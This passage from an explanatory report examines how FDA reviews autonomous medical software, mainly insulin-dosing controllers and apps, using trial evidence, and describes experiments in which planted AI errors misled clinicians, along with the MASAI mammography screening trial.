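3. Every five minutes it increases, decreases or pauses the insulin to bring glucose toward a target, which the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL.
4. If no readings arrive for 20 minutes, the pump delivers no more than a preprogrammed background rate.

Engineers call SmartAdjust a "hybrid" system because patients still request extra insulin at meals. No clinician or patient approves its automatic adjustments, so it belongs at or near the most autonomous level of the American Medical Association's scale.

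### From premarket approval to 510(k)

The first system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, needed premarket approval, which FDA granted in 2016. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) explains that FDA at the time treated the controlling software as part of a single, fixed Class III system.

FDA then created a separate device type for each part. MedTech Dive reported that Dexcom's glucose sensor received a De Novo grant in March 2018, Tandem's pump became the first of its type in February 2019, and Tandem's controller, Control-IQ, followed on December 13, 2019. Other makers could then file a 510(k) for a sensor, a pump or a controller. Insulet did so for SmartAdjust, using a later version of Control-IQ as the predicate.

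All three products adjust insulin by themselves, and Control-IQ can also give an extra dose when it predicts high glucose, according to Innolitics. Autonomy therefore did not decrease as the review became lighter. FDA eased its review because it had found special controls it trusted for each part, much as it had with mammography software.

The makers still ran clinical trials. Most of the results below use "time in range," the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

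| Device | Route | Main trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G, 2016 | Premarket approval | About 120 people with type 1 diabetes, three months, no control group | No severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis |
| Control-IQ, 2019 | De Novo | 168 people with type 1 diabetes, six months, randomized | Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the software and stayed at 59% without it |
| SmartAdjust for type 1 diabetes, 2022 | 510(k) | 240 people, 13 weeks, no control group | Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children under 14 and from 64.7% to 73.9% in older participants |
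| SmartAdjust for type 2 diabetes, 2024 | 510(k) | 289 adults, 13 weeks, no control group | Better blood sugar control than before the study |

These trials measured patients' health more directly than the trials of IDx-DR did, because a glucose sensor records the effect of each dose within hours. Children in the SmartAdjust trial gained almost four hours a day in the target glucose range. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether patients avoided the blindness, kidney failure or nerve damage that diabetes can cause over decades.

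Insulet also tested SmartAdjust in stages, a precaution that trials of diagnostic software rarely need. In a preliminary study of 36 people, 16 spent their first two days with the device under supervision in a hotel or rental house. The other 20 could start at home only after the first 16 had finished their stay. Staff received live alerts throughout.

Control-IQ has the best evidence of the three because its trial was randomized. Muoio reported for MobiHealthNews that FDA based its decision on that trial. A study without a control group can only compare participants with their own past, and they may improve because they get training and attention, or because they joined when their diabetes was unusually bad.

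The control group in the Control-IQ trial also received the attention that comes with a study, though, and their time in range did not change. Such attention therefore probably explains little of the gain in SmartAdjust's type 1 trial. The type 2 result is harder to interpret because participants who had previously injected insulin got a pump and a sensor along with the software, and any of these might have helped.

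Trials of this size can also miss rare harms. Three of the 240 people in the type 1 trial had severe hypoglycemia, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device. One child developed ketoacidosis, possibly related to the device, after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body. Testing the algorithm alone would not be enough, because the software can calculate a reasonable dose that never reaches the patient. FDA reported no serious adverse events related to SmartAdjust in the type 2 study.

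Tandem itself now uses the lighter 510(k) route. FDA cleared Control-IQ+ in May 2025, 68 days after receiving the submission, and FDA's database links the clearance to a clinical trial.

### Which of these devices count as AI

A device can be highly autonomous without AI. Agler defines autonomous devices as those that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention." The examples include implanted heart devices that correct abnormal rhythms, a technology much older than today's machine learning.

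FDA's summary of SmartAdjust describes predictions from sensor readings and the user's settings, and does not mention AI or machine learning. Whether such a controller is AI depends on how broadly one defines the term. People also disagree about d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. Innolitics' *d-Nav System* describes its logic as rule-based, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Education and Management* calls it a machine learning method.

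UpDoc, another insulin app, uses fixed rules to calculate the dose. Patients can talk to the app, but the conversational part, which most people would call AI, has the least control over treatment.

### Dose advice for people who inject insulin

Most people who take insulin inject it instead of using a pump, and they usually need several dose changes before reaching the right dose. Clinics often make these changes only at visits every three to six months. Apps such as d-Nav and UpDoc adjust the dose between visits. The patient still has to inject the insulin, and could notice if a recommended dose looks wrong.

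FDA cleared Hygieia's insulin-dosing app, d-Nav, on February 4, 2019, with an older dose calculator, My Insulin Doser, as the predicate. A clinician enters the starting dose and treatment plan. The app then sends new doses to the patient "without concurrence from the prescriber." It can lower a dose daily but raise it at most once a week, and it generally limits each change to 20%.

According to Innolitics, Hygieia's submission contained bench tests of the software and human factors tests but no clinical trial data. Muoio reported in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* that a randomized trial of d-Nav appeared in the *Lancet* that same month. Patients who had d-Nav and professional support improved more than those who had the support alone. The service Muoio describes also includes a small team of health professionals, so the trial does not show how well the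 app would work by itself.

UpDoc named d-Nav as its predicate. FDA (2025) received the submission, K253281, on September 29, 2025 and cleared it on December 23. The product is for adults with type 2 diabetes and works as follows:

1. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. A glucose meter or sensor can also send readings directly.
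3. The software applies the clinician's rules. By default it changes a dose by no more than 20%, and it waits 3 to 10 days between increases, depending on the insulin.
4. The patient receives the new dose or another instruction, such as to eat something sweet or seek medical help.

UpDoc can change a patient's treatment without approval, but only within limits a clinician has set for that patient. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to get medical attention. Repeated dose reductions prompt a clinician to review the case.

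### The evidence for UpDoc

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc marks clinical studies "Not applicable," and the company's own summary states that "No clinical testing was performed." FDA relied on usability studies, software documentation and the comparison with d-Nav.

Because a wrong dose could injure someone, UpDoc had to document its software at the "major" level of concern, the highest category in the 2005 FDA guidance it cited. The documents covered the software's requirements, tests, hazards and cybersecurity. This evidence can show that the program follows its rules, for example by never exceeding the maximum dose, but it cannot show that the rules suit a particular patient.

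FDA had reasons to accept this. The rules come from the patient's clinician, and doctors already give some patients written instructions for adjusting their own insulin, a practice that several studies have found safe and effective. But the comparison with d-Nav adds little clinical evidence, because Hygieia's submission for d-Nav did not include a trial either.

The device category for dose calculators also required less than the one for pump controllers. FDA classifies dose calculators under a regulation for the "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator," which it wrote for devices that estimate normal lung function. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that this regulation lacks the detailed special controls that come with many newer device types.

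UpDoc's founders had run a trial of a related product at Stanford. The trial randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice app or usual care for eight weeks (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023, *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*).

| Outcome | Voice app (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
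| Reached the glucose goal by eight weeks | 81% | 25% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Doses taken as directed, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild hypoglycemia | 11 | 10 |

The benefit is large for such a small trial. Much of it probably came from changing the dose more often, which a nurse could also do by telephone. The figure for doses taken is based on patients' logs, and people in the usual-care group may have taken insulin without recording it.

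The trial provides less evidence about safety. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia, but only 16 people used the app, so the true risk over eight weeks could still have been as high as about 17%.

The trial also tested a different product from the one FDA cleared. The app ran on an Amazon smart speaker and used fixed rules, and Nayak and colleagues did not design the AI to decide the dose. According to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), the founders started UpDoc three months after the trial ended. The results support only the general approach of frequent, rule-based dose changes through conversation.

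### Whether FDA has cleared a language model

On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). FDA's public documents neither confirm nor refute this claim. They describe a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" that accepts speech and text but do not mention a language model.

Innolitics initially could not tell whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one. It found 2024 press coverage that described UpDoc's technology as using several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. UpDoc's patents also describe a language model that gathers information and a separate algorithm that sets the dose. The product therefore probably includes a language model, but older press coverage and patents cannot establish what was in the version FDA reviewed.

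Two law firms have since linked the announcement to the December clearance. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* attributes the claim of being first to the company. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the language model as handling the conversation while a "locked-down, deterministic algorithm" calculates doses. Neither firm cites evidence that FDA tested the model.

However, after FDA released its August discussion paper, a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service had reached a similar conclusion in June. The MedTech Dive article also quoted UpDoc's chief executive but did not address the apparent contradiction.

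UpDoc and the spokesperson could both be right if FDA counts a device as generative AI only when the generated text is part of the medical function it reviews. By that definition, UpDoc's language model would be a way to enter data, like a keypad, and the medical function would be the dose calculation. The spokesperson's reported statement does not include FDA's criteria for counting these devices, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

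The records clearly show that FDA cleared an insulin-dose calculator that patients can talk to. UpDoc, the company, says a language model handles the conversation. Its announcement also describes software that arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care, but the clearance covers insulin management. The clearance is not a precedent for a language model that chooses a treatment.

The conversation still carries some risk when fixed rules set the dose. Suppose a patient's plan calls for fasting glucose between 80 and 130 mg/dL, and the app averages three readings. The true readings are 100, 105 and 95, which average 100, so the dose should stay the same. If the app records the 95 as 195, the average becomes 133, and the rules, though applied correctly, may call for more insulin than the patient needs.

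Innolitics identifies this as the main risk of such a design. A maker could reduce the risk by having patients confirm each number on the screen. It could also measure how often the app records wrong values with different accents, background noise and unclear answers. FDA's public summary includes no such error rate, but UpDoc's authorized plan for later changes requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic.

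### What a usability study can show

In a usability study for a device like UpDoc, patients and clinicians attempt the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm. A patient might have to report a low reading, find the new dose and respond when the app locks. A clinician might have to set the maximum dose. Observers record errors and near misses, and ask participants what confused them.

UpDoc's participants included patients with different levels of experience with technology and diabetes, along with clinicians who manage the disease. FDA concluded that both groups could perform the critical tasks safely, but its summary does not give the number of participants or their error rate.

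This evidence is useful because many dosing mistakes have nothing to do with the algorithm. For example, a patient might mistake the old dose for the new one, or a clinician might enter 40 units instead of 14. A clinical trial could show good average results even if a confusing screen caused a few such errors.

A usability study is much less likely to reveal rare errors than common ones. With 15 patients, an error that one in ten patients would make has a 79% chance of occurring at least once during the study. For an error that one in a hundred would make, the chance falls to 14%. If 100,000 people later used the app, about 1,000 of them would make that rarer error.

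Participants in a usability study also do not use the device for months, so the study cannot show whether patients will keep logging their glucose or whether the doses will control it. It cannot estimate how often the app's advice will cause hypoglycemia either, because participants in a simulated task do not inject the insulin.

People may also understand advice and decide not to follow it. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes one by Unsworth and colleagues in which adults with type 1 diabetes used an adaptive AI dose calculator and an ordinary calculator for 12 weeks each. The AI calculator was safe but did not improve blood sugar. Participants accepted 79% of its mealtime recommendations, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's, a problem that a usability study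 would probably have missed. The analysis covered only 33 people, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

### Dosing without a clinician's settings

MODI, a newer app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, gives the clinician less control than UpDoc does. It uses glucose sensor readings to adjust injected insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that clinicians do not have to set the dosing parameters in advance or approve each change. MODI still requires a prescription, and FDA cleared it through a 510(k).

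Clinical evidence matters more for MODI than for UpDoc. Clinicians using UpDoc supply the rules and are responsible for whether they suit the patient, but MODI's algorithm takes over more of that judgment, which a usability study cannot test. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* lists a 13-week safety trial without a control group as still enrolling. The trial also includes people with type 1 diabetes, whom the clearance does not cover, so DreaMed may intend it to support a later expansion of the clearance.

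DreaMed's earlier product, Advisor Pro, was less autonomous because it gave insulin recommendations to clinicians instead of patients. It still needed a De Novo grant, which is a more demanding route, probably because it had no predicate. Its clinical evidence was thin. According to Innolitics, one study compared 6 patients whose treatment followed the software's advice with 7 whose treatment followed an expert physician's.

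### Surgical cameras and instrument markers

FDA's public examples of autonomy in the operating room are so far limited to small tasks. Moon Surgical's Maestro system (K242323) recognizes a surgeon's instruments on video and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centered. Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide (K253984) also tracks instruments, but only marks where on the screen one left the view. Agler describes both as AI-enabled, and their submission numbers show that both went through the 510(k) route.

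Maestro moves the camera, while Touch Surgery Aide gives the surgeon information, so they can fail in different ways. A wrong mark from Touch Surgery Aide might lead the surgeon to look in the wrong place. A wrong movement by Maestro could take a bleeding vessel out of view at a critical moment. But Maestro's autonomy is limited to moving the camera, which does not cut tissue, and the surgeon is present and can see that the picture has moved.

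Recorded video can show how often such software loses track of an instrument. Tests with surgeons are better for measuring whether they notice a bad movement and how quickly they regain control. Agler also lists bench, animal and clinical studies as possible ways to address the risks of autonomy, and warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval. Software that made an incision by itself would be much more likely to need that approval than software that moves a camera.

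FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices in late September 2026. Taylor reports that finalizing it quickly is one of the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Automated prescription renewals

In early 2026, Utah launched a program in which AI handles prescription refills, which previously required a doctor. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were wary of it.

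Renewing a drug at the same dose will often be safer than changing an insulin dose, but the software still has to detect when a patient should stop taking the drug, perhaps because of pregnancy, failing kidneys or a dangerous interaction with a new medicine. UpDoc receives glucose readings that can reveal a bad dose within days. Patients on many other drugs have no comparable measurement at home, so an inappropriate renewal could go unnoticed for months.

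State law can determine who may renew a prescription, but not whether the software that does so is a medical device under federal law. That depends on the maker's intended use. Software that renews prescriptions without a clinician would not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, but it would be a device only if it also met the federal definition. The maker would have a stronger argument that the software falls outside that definition if it only passes along a doctor's standing order than if it judges whether treatment should continue.

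## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the software's errors

FDA often accepts less evidence when a clinician will check the software's output before it affects a patient. It authorized ContaCT without a reader study partly because radiologists would still read every scan. This reasoning assumes that clinicians will notice and correct the software's errors. FDA acknowledged in 2026 that users may not readily detect errors. Researchers have tested the assumption by deliberately giving clinicians wrong output.

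### Planted errors in breast and chest images

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

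Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar experiment with 20 radiology residents. The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose a next step such as a biopsy or routine screening. The researchers deliberately made some of the estimates wrong.

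| Study and readers | Correct decisions with right advice | Correct decisions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman, residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman, residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the senior residents' performance stayed steady when the software was wrong. They had an easier task than Dratsch's radiologists, because the written descriptions stated the findings and every wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points. Residents could check the estimate against the text, while a radiologist looking at an unclear shadow has less to check the software's answer against.

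The five radiologists in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) also read the same images without AI. They used chest X-rays to decide which of 90 patients needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong. When the fake AI called cancers normal, the radiologists missed 33.0% of them, compared with 2.7% when they read the same X-rays without AI. For healthy patients whom the fake AI called abnormal, unnecessary CT recommendations rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The figures for missed cancers come from only four X-rays, or 20 readings per session, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

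Software can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 exams with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. FDA's case for triage software depends on clinicians reading unflagged images as carefully as they would without the software, and these results give some reason to doubt that they will.

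Doctors also defer to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. But a faulty program can affect more patients than a colleague's mistake usually does, because it can repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it.

### Errors that real software makes

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists with real errors from a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI had falsely marked. With AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most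 experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without AI.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the harm from extra follow-up compares with the harm from a missed aneurysm.

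*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much larger trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model, which helps separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's incorrect diagnosis.

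Automation bias explains few of the 93 wrong readings. In 81 of them, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist went from right to wrong by adopting the model's error. By comparison, 477 readings went from wrong to right with AI. The model tended to fail on cases that people also find hard.

The pathologists were still not reliable at catching errors. By the trial's counts, they were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they abandoned a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of the readings where they had one. The overall result was good because the model was rarely wrong.

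Device makers could report the same breakdown from the reader studies they already run. If 12 radiologists each read 200 cases and the software is wrong on 20 of them, the study includes 240 readings in which a radiologist saw incorrect software output. An average across all cases doesn't show how the radiologists did on those 240 readings.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

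Physicians who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points. Participants could ignore the suggestions, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

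*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a voice assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it or any other reference source.

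When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Simpler studies that only count how often clinicians agree with a wrong answer overstate automation bias, because some clinicians would have made the same mistake alone.

### Whether clinicians and AI do better together

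Studies have seldom found that clinicians using AI outperform both the software and unaided colleagues, as they would if they followed its good advice and rejected its bad advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a study in which 227 radiologists interpreted chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a finding by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated those predictions as independent of their own impressions, although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the software to the same error, their agreement adds little evidence that the reading is correct.

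Giving AI too little weight is compatible with automation bias. A radiologist may dismiss correct advice on one image and accept wrong advice on the next, because it is hard to tell which advice to trust.

Trials of language models have had mixed results. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reported that a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%.

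In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve cooperation between 70 clinicians and GPT-4 by having the AI list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, and the unaided score was 75%. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither group using the AI scored significantly differently from the AI alone.

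The unaided score came from the clinicians' first answers, which they later revised, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time.

These results could support more autonomy for the software, since a clinician who doesn't improve its accuracy is an expensive safeguard. But written cases contain facts that another clinician has already gathered and selected, so a high score on them does not show that a model could examine a patient or notice that an important fact is missing.

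### Loss of skill after regular use

A clinician is a weaker safeguard if using the software erodes the skill needed to check it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, comparing procedures done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

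Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so doctors should have found more of them, which makes the decline harder to dismiss. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed.

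A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, with more than 4,700 matched procedures, found no decline in unaided detection, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this result reassuring but notes that the study covered one center and that the software's developers helped conduct it. Neither study settles the question, and a typical reader study cannot settle it either, because the readers use the software for a few sessions rather than months.

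### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomized trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

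*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds that were either missed at the last screening or not yet visible then. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

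| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The totals imply that at most about 15% of the women in that group had a second reader, so the AI replaced one of the two readers for most of them.

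The trial mainly aimed to show that interval cancers would not become much more common. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper end of the interval was just below the researchers' limit of a 20% increase. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, in which case earlier treatment could help. Others might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so its results cannot show how many were of each kind.

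MASAI also did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software. Its results do not separate the mistakes that someone caught from those that nobody did. They show that screening can work well even if radiologists miss some of the software's errors, because the software also finds cancers that radiologists would have missed.

### One program with different levels of autonomy

FDA has cleared the version of Transpara used in MASAI. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes its intended use as helping radiologists interpret mammograms. In MASAI, Transpara also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. This gave it more influence over each woman's care than its intended use would, although a radiologist still read every image.

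*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI acted as an independent third reader of mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A clinic could also let software clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist, which would make the software autonomous.

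The MASAI results therefore support one way of using Transpara and not the others. They also transfer poorly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each screening mammogram. An American clinic has no second reading to eliminate, so a similar reduction in work would mean that no radiologist read some of the mammograms. A maker would need new evidence to sell its software for that purpose.

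### Why laboratory and clinical results differ

The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases in the Dratsch experiment and in half of the cases for the misled group in Pakistan, far more often than in the pathology trial. The error rate can determine whether the software helps. Suppose a radiologist is right 90% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Her accuracy with the software falls to 81.5% if it is wrong in 30% of cases, but rises to 94.1% if it is wrong in 2%. She benefits as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 11% of cases.

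Rare errors may be harder to catch, because a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results has less reason to check the next one. If this radiologist trusted the software so much that she was right in only 10% of the cases it got wrong, her overall accuracy at a 2% error rate would still be 93.3%. Her overall accuracy would change little, but patients with wrong software results would be much worse off. An experiment with many planted errors is better for estimating the risk to those patients than a clinical trial, which is better suited to estimating the overall effect.

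Time pressure is another difference between these experiments and clinical practice. Bernstein and colleagues note that their radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration and were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. Fatigue could make people more likely to accept the software's suggestions. However, *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which time pressure weakened one form of bias, where the AI reinforces a pathologist's mistake by agreeing with it. It is not clear which effect would be stronger in a busy hospital.

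Participants in these experiments, like those in regulatory reader studies, know they are being tested and may search harder for mistakes because they suspect a trick. Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth radiologist from the analysis partly because that person had begun to guess the study's purpose. Participants also face no legal consequences for a mistake. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so experiments may underestimate how many unnecessary tests false alarms cause in practice.

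*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in routine care, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. It compared the notes of physicians who had received an assessment with the notes of those who had not, and found no detectable difference. This suggests that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions, but it does not show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

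### Design features that help or hurt

Marking the areas that software flags as suspicious appears to help radiologists catch its errors. When the fake AI in Bernstein's study drew a box around each suspicious area, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers it had wrongly labeled normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The X-rays wrongly labeled normal had no boxes, but the researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. The session with boxes always came last, however, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

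Record-keeping had a smaller effect. When Bernstein told radiologists that the hospital would not keep the AI result, the rate of unnecessary CT recommendations on the falsely flagged X-rays fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. People may disagree with software more readily if nobody can later hold the disagreement against them.

A clinic can also withhold the output. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists made their initial readings without seeing the AI's result, so it could not bias them, and adding the AI as a third reader worked better than two radiologists alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of 227 radiologists, found that AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the software's confidence was high, while uncertain predictions made performance worse. He proposes showing AI output only to clinicians who are unsure, and letting AI read the cases where its confidence is high. Letting it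 read cases would give it much more autonomy than hiding a score would.

Everett's trial gives little support to the safeguard of having clinicians answer before they see the AI's opinion. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, and clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers also saw signs that the model's analysis was less independent when it had the clinician's answer, even though it was instructed to analyze the case first.

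Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study of 46 physicians, those who were right at first resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when it had a citation, 77% of the time instead of 34%. They seem to have treated a citation more as a reason to trust the answer than as a way to check it. This raises a concern about FDA's policy on decision-support software, which encourages makers to show clinicians the sources behind a recommendation.

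FDA's preference for lists over single answers may have a similar weakness. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with different forms of advice from GPT-4. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed that choice at least 63% of the time, compared with at most 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis.

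Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect on the radiologists' accuracy.

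## Change control plans and the tests agreed in advance

A trial or reader study tests one version of a program. Suppose a company uses more X-rays to retrain a program that detects collapsed lungs. The old version found 90 of 100 collapsed lungs. The new version finds 93 of the same 100 but misses 4 that the old one found. The new version is probably better, but the old results no longer describe it exactly.

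A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where most changes that affect safety or effectiveness need a supplement. A maker can avoid these submissions by not changing the model. When FDA finalized its guidance on change control plans in 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked," meaning their algorithms could not change over time. But a locked model can lose accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European law.

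A device maker can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its submission. The plan describes future changes to the device and the tests that each change must pass. If FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes later without a new submission.

### From a discussion paper to section 515C

FDA first proposed such plans in a 2019 discussion paper, which covered only software that is a medical device by itself and asked the public 18 questions. No law specifically authorized such plans until December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The guidance covers AI in any device, including software that controls hardware.

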